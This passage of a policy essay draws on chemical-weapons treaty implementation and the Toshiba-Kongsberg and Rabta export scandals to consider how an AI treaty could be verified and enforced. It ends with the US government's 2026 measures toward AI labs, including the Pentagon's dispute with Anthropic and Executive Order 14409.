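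By then the OPCW had carried out more than 300 industrial inspections in other countries, some of them at foreign subsidiaries of American companies, as the same office, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, reported in May 2000. The OPCW had planned to inspect American plants in 1999 but moved some of those visits to other countries, whose governments resented the extra burden on their own companies.

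Until October 1998 the president wanted to comply but lacked the legal power, which makes this a fairly clear case of involuntary defection. Nothing in this history suggests that the United States was hiding a weapons programme in its ink factories. The later delay is harder to excuse, because by then the administration had the statute it needed. A rival considering an AI pledge has reason to worry that a dispute about Iran was enough to hold up the chemical provisions, even though they had broad support.

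China ratified the Convention on the same day as the United States. Its cabinet, the State Council, had issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, more than a year before the treaty came into force. A government that can make rules without waiting for its legislature can implement a treaty sooner, although it may also find those rules easier to change. An AI treaty could avoid a delay like the American one by coming into force only after each party has passed its implementing law and issued the regulations.

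### What Congress held back

The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* makes it a crime to develop, produce, possess or use a chemical weapon, and allows the death penalty if someone dies as a result. It also gives the United States several ways to limit inspections.

Section 307 lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the treaty does not contain. Critics whom Bowman cites warned that the clause could put the United States in breach and would encourage other countries to copy it, even if no president ever used it. A refusal would breach the treaty, because under international law a state cannot use its own statute as an excuse.

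Section 304 forbids inspectors to send samples to a laboratory outside the United States. The ban is meant to protect trade secrets and national security, but it also means that any off-site test takes place in the country being inspected. It changes little for ordinary organic chemical plants, where the treaty already lets the host government refuse off-site analysis. It could matter a great deal in a challenge inspection, because the accusing state would have to trust a test done on the accused state's territory.

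A company may also refuse entry "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then get a warrant. For a routine visit, a judge must issue one if the paperwork is in order. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant and probable cause, meaning specific evidence of a violation. A foreign government's suspicion may not meet that standard, particularly if it is based on intelligence that the foreign government won't share. The treaty makes some allowance for constitutional limits on searches, so the warrant requirement departs less from the treaty than section 307 does.

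Smaller provisions protect companies. They need not report certain by-products in their waste, an exemption Congress wrote mainly for paper manufacturers. An FBI agent must accompany each inspection team, but officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not. Congress presumably wanted to reassure companies that a weapons inspection would not lead to a fine for an unrelated violation.

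The Commerce Department added its own limits. It said it lacked money and staff, so it planned to host fewer visits than the OPCW wanted and no more than one team at a time.

### The Bond case

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her friend Myrlinda Haynes pregnant. Over several months in 2006 and 2007, Bond spread toxic chemicals on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob. Haynes suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 Act, which defines a chemical weapon to include any toxic chemical intended for a forbidden purpose.

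Bond argued that Congress had no power to punish an ordinary local assault, even to carry out a treaty. The main precedent, *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), was against her. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a law that protected migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, reasoning that if a treaty is valid, so is a law necessary to carry it out. By that reasoning, a treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack.

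In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices ruled for Bond, but on different grounds. Six, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, held that the Act did not cover Bond's conduct because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to take over the policing of local crime from the states. This let them avoid the constitutional question. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the Act plainly covered Bond's conduct and was unconstitutional to that extent, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito also wanted to limit the treaty power. *Missouri v. Holland* therefore still stands, but the court has not decided how far Congress may go in carrying out a treaty when its other powers are not enough to support the law.

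This uncertainty is probably a minor problem for an AI treaty. Training a large model for sale is interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate without a treaty. The uncertainty would matter more if a statute covered, for example, someone altering a model at home for private use. More practically, the ruling means that if Congress wants a statute to reach conduct that states normally police, it has to say so explicitly.

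### How many members have complete laws

Twenty-eight years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, about a third of its members still lacked complete legislation. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that, as of July 31, 2025, 130 of the 193 members had laws covering all the basic measures, such as prohibitions, penalties, control of transfers and jurisdiction over nationals abroad. Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had no law or had not reported one. Members evidently found it easier to set up an office than to pass a law, since 192 had a national authority.

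Member states report these figures themselves. When a government did not answer the 2025 questionnaire, the OPCW generally kept its previous entry, and only nine of the 27 states without reported legislation replied. Many of the states with gaps have little chemical industry, so the risk is smaller than it appears from the total. Even a complete law shows only that a government has power over its companies. Britain blamed the Russian state, a fellow member, for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, which a law on private firms would not have prevented.

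The OPCW planned about 200 industry inspections a year in 2024 and 2025, roughly 130 of them at plants in the fourth category. The usual number before the pandemic was 241. The members' budget provides for a return to 241 in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*.

### An AI law on the same pattern

An AI statute could make it a crime to exceed the ceiling from the earlier example, 10^27 operations in a single training run. A lab planning a run of between 10^26 and 10^27 operations would have to declare it in advance and accept inspection. A run of between 10^25 and 10^26 would only have to be declared. The numbers are illustrative, but the tenfold steps copy Schedule 2.

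*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names two violations that inspectors would need to detect: unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. The statute should therefore cover data centres as well as models. It could require the owner of any site with the capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip from 2022, to declare it. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a site just under the threshold would need about eight years to reach 10^27 operations. To finish in 90 days, a lab would have to combine about 32 such sites. Newer chips are faster, so the law should set the threshold in operations per second rather than number of chips.

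Labs would declare their runs, and data-centre owners would separately declare their capacity and largest customers, so the two sets of declarations could be compared. Chemical declarations already allow a similar comparison, because governments report exports and imports by country, and the exporter's figures should match the importer's. A lab that split a forbidden run between data centres would have to hide it from every owner, or rent through front companies.

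The national authority would collect the declarations and pass them on. In the United States, this authority could be the Commerce Department, which already hosts the chemical inspectors. The inspectors could come from an international body, or from the other party if only two states had signed. Wasil and colleagues describe visits to data centres, chip factories and developers, with interviews, document audits and possibly code reviews. They add that data-centre visits could probably reveal a forbidden run only if the chips keep logs of their activity. Such logs would serve the same purpose as samples taken at a chemical plant.

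The crimes would include exceeding the ceiling, knowingly supplying the compute for a forbidden run, filing a false declaration, obstructing an inspection, and publishing or transferring a model from a forbidden run. The fines would have to be far larger than those in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which sets a maximum of $25,000 a day for blocking an inspection, or about $9 million a year. A frontier lab might be willing to pay that much to keep its work private.

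Trade secrets are harder to protect in AI than in chemistry, but the 1998 Act has several protections worth copying. Facility agreements list in advance what inspectors may not see, officials who leak business information face up to five years in prison, and a company can claim compensation from the government if an inspector takes its secrets. Once the company shows a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. The Act also normally keeps research data away from inspectors, but an AI statute could not simply repeat that rule, because the records of a training run are research data. Inspectors could start with chip counts, logs and electricity use, and look at code only if those records were inconsistent. Shih and colleagues also discuss "proof-based" verification, which might let a lab demonstrate compliance while revealing less, but they caution that the mechanisms they cover vary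 in maturity.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union already has a binding law on advanced models, the AI Act (2024), but did not pass it to implement a treaty. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

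| | US chemical weapons law | Outline AI law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Tonnes of a chemical per year | Operations per run, and data-centre capacity | Operations used in training |
| Central prohibition | Any chemical weapon | Any run above the ceiling | No limit on model size |
| Who declares | Plant operators | Labs and data-centre owners | Model providers |
| Who inspects | OPCW, with American escorts | International or joint inspectors, with national escorts | The Commission and experts it appoints |
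| Penalties for companies | Fines and loss of export rights | Fines in proportion to revenue | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Military activity | Covered | Covered, with restricted access | Excluded if exclusively military |

The Commission can demand documents, examine a model directly and order a provider to withdraw it from the European market. These powers also cover American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe, so the Commission may learn things about a lab that the lab's own government does not know. But the law's reach depends on access to the European market, so a lab that trains a model in Texas or Hangzhou and never offers it in Europe has no obligations to the Commission. The Act does not provide for foreign inspectors, so the American and Chinese governments would have to rely on the Commission's account of what it found.

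The Act is most useful to a treaty as a working example of declarations and incident reports. It has already required companies to count the operations used in training and report when the total passes a threshold.

### Where the comparison may fail

Chemical thresholds can stay fixed because chemistry changes slowly. The members did not change the schedules until 2019, when they added the family of nerve agents behind the Salisbury attack, and governments then had to update their national rules. AI thresholds would need updating sooner. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, four years after a treaty was signed, a lab could do with 10^27 operations what would have taken 64 times as many at signing. Under the AI Act, the Commission can adjust the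 compute threshold without a new statute. A treaty would need a similar procedure, and each party would worry that the other would use it to gain an advantage.

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers new weapons because it bans any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, whether or not the chemical appears in the treaty's lists, called schedules. The schedules only determine what governments monitor. AI has no obvious equivalent, since the same training run can produce a coding assistant and a system for hacking power stations. A ban based on purpose would be too vague to check, and a size limit would go out of date.

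The politics also differ. For most chemical companies, the treaty affected side products or paperwork. They also had a commercial reason to support it, because from April 2000 members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. An AI ceiling would restrict the main product of a handful of companies on which governments increasingly depend. If paper manufacturers could get an exemption from Congress, frontier labs can expect more favourable treatment still. But a few firms are much easier to monitor than many. Inspectors can visit a chemical plant only once in decades, but they could keep a permanent office at every very large data centre. A treaty could also give the labs a commercial reason to support it, for example by allowing members to sell advanced chips only to one another.

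A more serious difficulty is that AI models can be copied. Inspectors can watch a government burn its chemical weapons, as they did until the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in 2023, but a lab can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy. Annual reports on past activity would therefore come too late, so an AI treaty would have to rely on advance declarations and on stopping a training run before it finished. The five-day notice for unplanned Schedule 2 work is a small precedent, although inspectors would want more than five days for a training run that takes months.

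Military use of AI may be the hardest problem to solve. Under the chemical treaty, armies must give up a weapon entirely, so they have little to hide from inspectors apart from their defences. But armed forces want to use the same AI models that companies sell to the public, often in the same data centres. A clause like section 307 would let a government close almost any important site to inspectors by citing a defence contract. Exempting military systems, as the AI Act does, would encourage labs to relabel their largest runs as military. A better rule would count military runs towards the ceiling and specify exactly what the host may conceal. The host could hide the model, its data and its purpose, but would always have to show how many chips were running and how many operations they had performed.

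## Two failures by allied governments, Toshiba-Kongsberg and Rabta

In the 1980s, companies in Japan, Norway and West Germany sold military technology to countries that their governments wanted to keep it from. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for cutting ship propellers, and Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a poison gas plant. All three governments were American allies with no strategic reason to want these sales. The two cases therefore test whether a government that means what it promises can make its companies comply.

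### CoCom, an agreement without a treaty

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. Its members, eventually Japan and most of NATO, agreed on lists of goods that they would not sell to communist countries without every member's consent. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement" with no treaty behind it. CoCom had about a dozen staff and could not punish a member. Each government licensed and policed its own exporters, so a government that joined was making a pledge about what private firms would do.

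CoCom members had broken the rules before. In 1976 an American company wanted to sell metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, and Washington supported the sale because French firms already sold similar ones, though the French had never asked CoCom for permission. CoCom refused the American company because France would not admit to the sales. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, let a shipbuilder sell the Soviet Union an enormous floating dock even though the Defense Agency had warned that the dock could have military uses.

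### The propeller machines

In the autumn of 1979, a Soviet trade organisation asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, to find a supplier of computer-guided milling machines. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, reconstructs the deal. Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four machines for $17 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed at least 100 tonnes and could cut propellers up to 11 metres across. The Soviet buyers insisted on controllers, the computers that guide the cutting tool, from Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker. In April 1981, Kongsberg signed a contract worth about $2 million.

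A machine that can move along or around more axes at once can cut more complicated shapes. CoCom's rules allowed two axes, and these machines had nine. Both companies told their governments that they were exporting two-axis equipment, and Toshiba Machine added that a power company in Leningrad would use it. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard in 1983 and 1984. Customs officers in both countries relied on paperwork and were not equipped to examine such machines, a weakness that smugglers of AI chips still exploit. According to Wrubel, the model named in Toshiba Machine's application did not appear in the company's sales brochures, but no Japanese inspector questioned it.

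Senior managers knew what they were selling. Toshiba Corporation, the parent company, later hired lawyers to investigate, and the head of that team told The Christian Science Monitor that the sales "were authorized at the highest level" of Toshiba Machine. The Kongsberg division that made the controllers was close to bankruptcy. Wicken adds that many European engineers and businessmen saw CoCom's rules as a way to protect American industry, so breaking them may not have felt like a betrayal.

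### How the sale came to light

Hitori Kumagai ran Wako Koeki's Moscow office until the firm dismissed him. He reportedly demanded money from Toshiba for his silence and did not get it. In December 1985 he wrote to CoCom and described the deal. In the Japanese account, this letter exposed the sale, but Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* says both accounts may be true. No Japanese or Norwegian inspector discovered the sale in either account.

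Officials responded slowly at first. American officials apparently told Norway at a CoCom meeting in late January 1987, more than a year after Kumagai's letter. Wicken reports that Oslo took the news calmly because Washington often complained about its allies' exports, usually with little result. When the Japanese government began to investigate, Toshiba Machine's employees filed more false reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* recounts that the parent company's inquiry also described burned records and stifled whistleblowers. The affair became public only in late April 1987, when a Detroit newspaper reported it. In May, Norwegian police confirmed the American allegations and Japan arrested two Toshiba Machine employees.

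That October, Norwegian police reported that Kongsberg had sold 141 controllers to the Soviet Union since 1974, 112 of them in violation of CoCom's rules. Wicken points out that many of the 112 were three-axis models that governments normally licensed on request, but Kongsberg had not asked. By his count, only 17 gave the Soviet Union something that CoCom would not have accepted. The police also found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold machines with Kongsberg controllers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023) concludes that few NATO members seem to have enforced their laws adequately. Japan and Norway were probably unlucky to be exposed first, rather than unusually careless.

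### Penalties in three countries

Japan banned Toshiba Machine from trading with 14 communist countries for a year. A Tokyo court fined the company $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. The fine was less than a thousandth of the contract's value. The chairman and president of Toshiba Corporation resigned, although nobody had shown that they knew of the sale.

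Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information to the licensing authorities. It also began reviewing every export licence Kongsberg had received since 1970. Norwegian law allowed only two years to prosecute a breach of export controls. The last machines reached Leningrad in the first half of 1984, so the time limit for prosecuting the sale itself had probably run out before the Americans raised the matter.

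Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and the Senate voted to ban imports from both corporate groups for two to five years. According to Wrubel, the Reagan administration objected because it feared that other countries would retaliate and that CoCom's members would cooperate less, and large American companies that depended on Toshiba's parts lobbied against the ban. Meanwhile, the administration used its existing powers. A September 1987 paper, which the CIA (1987) later released, lists steps such as refusing to renew a Toshiba subsidiary's distribution licence and helping both firms rebuild their internal controls.

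The trade act that President Reagan signed in August 1988 was milder than the Senate's version, and Bown calls its sanctions "watered down". For three years, it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and barred the parent companies only from federal contracts, with exceptions to these penalties.

### Did the sale make Soviet submarines quieter?

Navies find submarines largely by listening for them, and much of a submarine's noise comes from its propeller. A Pentagon official estimated that the sale had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development. By this estimate, the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion over the next 15 to 20 years to offset that gain.

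There are several reasons to doubt these figures. Wicken points out that Soviet submarines were becoming quieter for other reasons. In March 1987 an American vice admiral, Bruce DeMars, told a Senate committee that design changes had reduced the noise from the submarines' equipment and from their hulls moving through the water. The Leningrad shipyard had also bought Kongsberg controllers for five-axis machines through a French company in the mid-1970s, when CoCom's members disagreed about whether the rules covered them. American officials also changed their minds about which machines mattered. According to Wrubel, by June 1987 they believed that submarine propellers were made on five-axis machines that Toshiba had sold separately, and that the nine-axis machines were for aircraft carriers.

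Each party in this dispute had an interest in the outcome. The Pentagon office that publicised the case was trying to stop Congress from loosening export controls, while Japan and the two companies wanted to avoid sanctions. The machines probably helped the Soviet navy, but the public evidence does not support a damage estimate in the tens of billions. A government can clearly break its pledge even when the damage is disputed, which is another reason to base AI agreements on acts that inspectors can check.

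### Imhausen-Chemie and the plant at Rabta

In November 1984 Imhausen-Chemie, a chemical company in Lahr, south-west Germany, agreed to sell the plans and know-how for a chemical plant to a company in Hong Kong for 32.4 million Deutschmarks. The plant was built at Rabta, south of Tripoli, and Libya said it would make medicines. German intelligence analysts who later studied the plans found that the plant was unusually large for making two drugs and had safety features that a medicine factory would not need.

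The best source on what Bonn knew is the federal government's own report to parliament (Bundesregierung 1989), which lists dozens of warnings and what each ministry did about them. The government was defending itself, but it published secret intelligence to do so, some of which is embarrassing.

In *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex*, US Senator Jesse Helms (1989) used this report to argue that the Germans "knew a lot and they knew it early". His earliest evidence was an entry for April 1980, in which the foreign intelligence service, the BND, reported that East and West German experts were helping Libya develop a poison gas plant. The German original is less damning, because the BND thought the plant might be an ordinary factory and ruled out knowing involvement by German companies.

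The response to a warning in July 1985 is harder to excuse. The West German embassy in Moscow passed on a tip that Imhausen had signed a contract in Hong Kong for a pharmaceutical project that also involved a German state-owned group. Specialists on the project suspected that the plant was really destined for Libya and would make poison gas. The licensing office checked its files and found no export licence applications from Imhausen. The BND replied that the technical detail behind the suspicion proved nothing. The report lists no further action against Imhausen until 1988.

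The government later described everything it had received before July 1988 as extremely vague. The embassy did call the tip conjecture, but it correctly named the company, its owner, the Hong Kong contract and the destination. A search for licence applications was also a poor test, since a company that hides its customer has no reason to apply for a licence.

By August 1987, satellite pictures had convinced the BND that Rabta was very probably a chemical weapons plant. In January 1988 the agency still believed no West German firm had helped build the plant. On May 18 an American paper named Imhausen, but the Finance Ministry did not order an audit because the paper gave too few details. Another friendly intelligence service named Imhausen in July. Customs investigators then began covert inquiries, and in October officials first told Chancellor Helmut Kohl. The American secretary of state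 and the director of the CIA gave him more information in Washington on November 15. Auditors did not enter Imhausen's offices until January 2, 1989, and by then the BND had heard that employees had taken documents abroad the previous spring.

### Bonn's denials

On January 1, 1989, the *New York Times* reported that West German firms had been instrumental in building the plant. Bonn flatly denied it, according to *Sordidness in Bonn*, published in the Los Angeles Times later that month. The auditors' first findings appeared to clear Imhausen, but within days government sources admitted that German companies had been involved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. Germans Confirm They Helped Libya*. Prosecutors opened a criminal case on January 13.

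Finance Minister Gerhard Stoltenberg defended the delay by saying that the BND had "emphatically urged" against a public investigation because it would endanger sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Confirms Libya Poison Gas Plant*. This may justify the secrecy in the autumn, but not the public denial in January, after Kohl had told his cabinet about the American evidence. In a resolution on January 18, the Bundestag, West Germany's parliament, regretted the government's contradictory and incomplete information and demanded a full report within a month.

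The auditors had found no illegal exports partly because the law had gaps. Since 1984 West Germany had required a licence to export equipment suitable for making chemical weapons, and the federal government noted that no other country yet did. But exporters of plans and know-how needed a licence only if the buyer was in a communist country, and it was not a crime for a German engineer to help build a poison gas plant abroad.

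### The trial and the German reforms

On January 25 investigators searched Imhausen and two related firms and took away about 75 boxes of documents. Police arrested the company's former head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, in May. In March 1990 prosecutors in Mannheim charged him with tax evasion and breaches of export law, alleging that he had played a "decisive role" in planning and building the plant, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. That June the court sentenced him to five years in prison. The investigation had covered 19 people, according to a parliamentary answer by the Bundesregierung, and one of its main targets was Salzgitter Industriebau, part of a group that the federal government had owned.

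The cabinet approved a reform plan on February 15, 1989, and parliament passed the main changes in 1990. Under the plan, Germans who helped anyone make chemical or biological weapons would face two to 15 years in prison, even if they did the work abroad. Exporters would need a licence to send sensitive know-how outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The maximum sentence for export offences would rise from three years to five, and prosecutors would no longer have to prove that an export had damaged foreign relations, only that it could. Companies would have to report sensitive business before they exported anything, and customs investigators would gain access to export declarations that officials had previously used mainly for statistics.

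### What each government lacked

| | Japan | Norway | West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | Supported CoCom, but the trade ministry alone decided on licences | Supported CoCom, but owned the exporter | Opposed chemical weapons, but was reluctant to burden trade |
| Power | The law covered the sale, with weak penalties | The law covered the sale, with two years to prosecute | The law did not cover know-how or work abroad |
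| Knowledge | False papers deceived the inspectors | False papers deceived the inspectors | Officials had an accurate tip in 1985 and did not pursue it |
| Reach | Lost once the machines left the country | Lost once the controllers left the country | Lost once the plans left the country |
| Who raised the alarm | A trading company's former employee, or the Pentagon | American officials | An informant in Moscow, then American intelligence |
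| From contract to criminal case | About six years | About six years | Just over four years |

All three governments failed to find out what their companies were doing, but for different reasons. Japan and Norway believed documents that their own companies had forged. In West Germany, the 1985 tip from Moscow reached two ministries, the BND and the licensing office, but none of them pursued it beyond a first check. In an AI agreement, the equivalent of a forged licence would be a lab's false declaration about a training run, which the data-centre owner's separate declaration should expose. Acting on a tip like the one from Moscow requires a single national authority that is responsible for following up suspicions and can inspect a company without first having evidence of a crime.

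Punishment came too late to undo the sales. The machines stayed in Leningrad, and when Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas that it had made at Rabta.

### Unable, or slow because trade mattered more?

All three governments could argue that they had been unable to prevent the sales. Determined managers had deceived the Japanese and Norwegian governments. The West German government had to find a few suspicious shipments among about 15 million exports a year, and it could not lawfully raid a company on a rumour. Nothing in the Norwegian study or the German report suggests that any cabinet wanted the sales to go through.

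However, each government had decided how hard to look for violations. Wrubel reports that six Norwegian officials oversaw export licensing, compared with 488 in one American office. In Japan, MITI promoted industry and also had sole authority over export licences. A Japanese newspaper reported that a MITI official had written a memo showing Toshiba Machine how to get around the rules. According to Wicken, Norway's trade minister attended the opening of Kongsberg's sales company in Moscow in 1986, while his ministry was responsible for Kongsberg's licences. This was a conflict of interest even if he did not know about the illegal sales. An opinion article in The New York Times (1989) accused Bonn of having "rarely done much to discover or stop dangerous exports". That is a critic's judgement, but the government's handling of the 1985 tip fits it.

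The speed of the reforms is the strongest evidence that the weakness was partly a choice. Japan's cabinet agreed to tougher penalties about three months after the scandal broke, and its trade ministry planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway proposed increasing its licensing staff by about 50 percent and extending the time limit for prosecution from two years to ten. The West German cabinet had a draft law about six weeks after the first denials. These reforms required no technology or knowledge that governments had lacked in 1980.

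In the governments' defence, the scandals changed what was politically possible. German business associations told the government in January 1989 that they understood the need for stricter controls, which they might well have fought a year earlier, so in Putnam's terms the win-set had grown. The most reasonable verdict is that these were involuntary defections for which the governments shared the blame, because they put off paying for enforcement until the harm from lacking it was obvious. Rivals can look for the same warning signs in an AI pledge: a handful of inspectors, a ministry that both promotes and polices the industry, and penalties smaller than the profit from one sale.

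### How the governments regained trust

Japan's fine was tiny, so the court sentences there probably did little to restore its allies' confidence. Those allies could more easily see Japan's new laws and staff. Nearly three years after the scandal, the National Academies found that Tokyo seemed committed to "a far more rigorous and visible system" of controls than ever before. The threat of American sanctions must have helped, since Japan and Norway tightened their rules while Congress was debating how to punish their companies. In July 1987 a Japanese minister made an emergency trip to Washington to argue against the import ban, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

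West Germany also regained some trust by admitting what it had known. Its government reported that American and Israeli leaders were satisfied with the planned reforms, although it had an interest in saying so. The new laws did not end the problem. In 1996 members of the Bundestag asked about allegations that three Germans had supplied Libya between 1990 and 1993 with control systems that could have been used in a second poison gas plant, in tunnels at Tarhuna.

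Both repairs depended on an alliance. The United States told its partners what it suspected, gave them time to investigate, and offered Japan an exchange of export control experts. But it still protected its sources. In December 1988 German officials asked for documents and for an American analyst who could testify in court, but at a meeting three weeks later the Americans produced no papers that investigators could use directly. The United States and China would probably share far less with each other. A government that receives a complaint from a rival about one of its labs should therefore expect only a name and a suspicion, and it will need inspectors who can find the evidence themselves.

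## What the United States government can make its AI firms do

No American statute gives the federal government a general power to license, inspect or halt the training of AI models. But in 2026 the Trump administration barred one frontier lab from Pentagon work, took two of that lab's models off the market and delayed a competitor's launch. It used laws Congress had written for other purposes, and sometimes no law at all.

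The missing statute matters because of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Harry Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised the seizure. A president who wants to hold a lab to a promise made abroad therefore needs either a statute that authorises doing so or the lab's consent.

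### Procurement and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

As a customer, the government can choose what it buys and on what terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

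On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4. That morning, a senior Pentagon official had emailed the company about a draft contract, writing that the two sides were "very close".

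The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. The first, section 3252 of Title 10, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage them, but not exclude it from other agencies or order contractors to boycott it. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March. On August 27, she ruled that Hegseth had exceeded the statute, that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company a fair process. By then the Pentagon had largely abandoned its main argument, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal.

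The second statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought one company's financial losses mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing "during an active military conflict". On September 25 they ruled two to one for the Pentagon. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority found officials "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the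 full court will probably agree to, because it has reversed several panel rulings in the executive's favor since 2018.

Some commentators believe Judge Lin went too far. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Judge Lin herself accepted that the Pentagon may buy AI from whomever it likes.

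The government can punish an AI firm severely through procurement. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. But a lab that can bear the loss may still train whatever it wants. The government was also demanding fewer restrictions, so the dispute is poor evidence that it would use procurement to enforce a limit.

The dispute also affects the understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare was only a contract term, and the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. In January, Hegseth had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. If suppliers accept the clause, China has to rely entirely on the Pentagon's own rules for keeping a person in charge.

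### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them first. Judge Lin pointed out in the order that this threat contradicted the designation, since using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court has decided whether the Act can force a lab to retrain a model or supply one without its usual restrictions.

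The Defense Production Act is an awkward basis for an order to stop training, because Congress designed it mainly to make companies produce things. Its power to collect information is more useful for supporting a compliance pledge. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used that power to require companies to report when they used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and to include the results of their safety tests. This requirement was close to the declaration system a treaty would need. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The Act's main powers also expire unless Congress keeps renewing them.

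### Executive Order 14409

Trump issued his own order on advanced models on June 2, 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which the National Security Agency (NSA) decides using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it because he feared it would hold back innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

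Section 3(c) provides that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump had little choice, because he invoked no statute and the courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory scheme.

A developer can therefore decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline, or if 30 days prove too short. The order also doesn't settle what happens if the testers object and the developer wants to go ahead. The process starts from a planned release, so a lab could train a very large model and use it only internally without going through the process. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) considers the design workable and thinks its main fault is that it isn't mandatory.

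### Export controls and the June withdrawal

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for general use. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.

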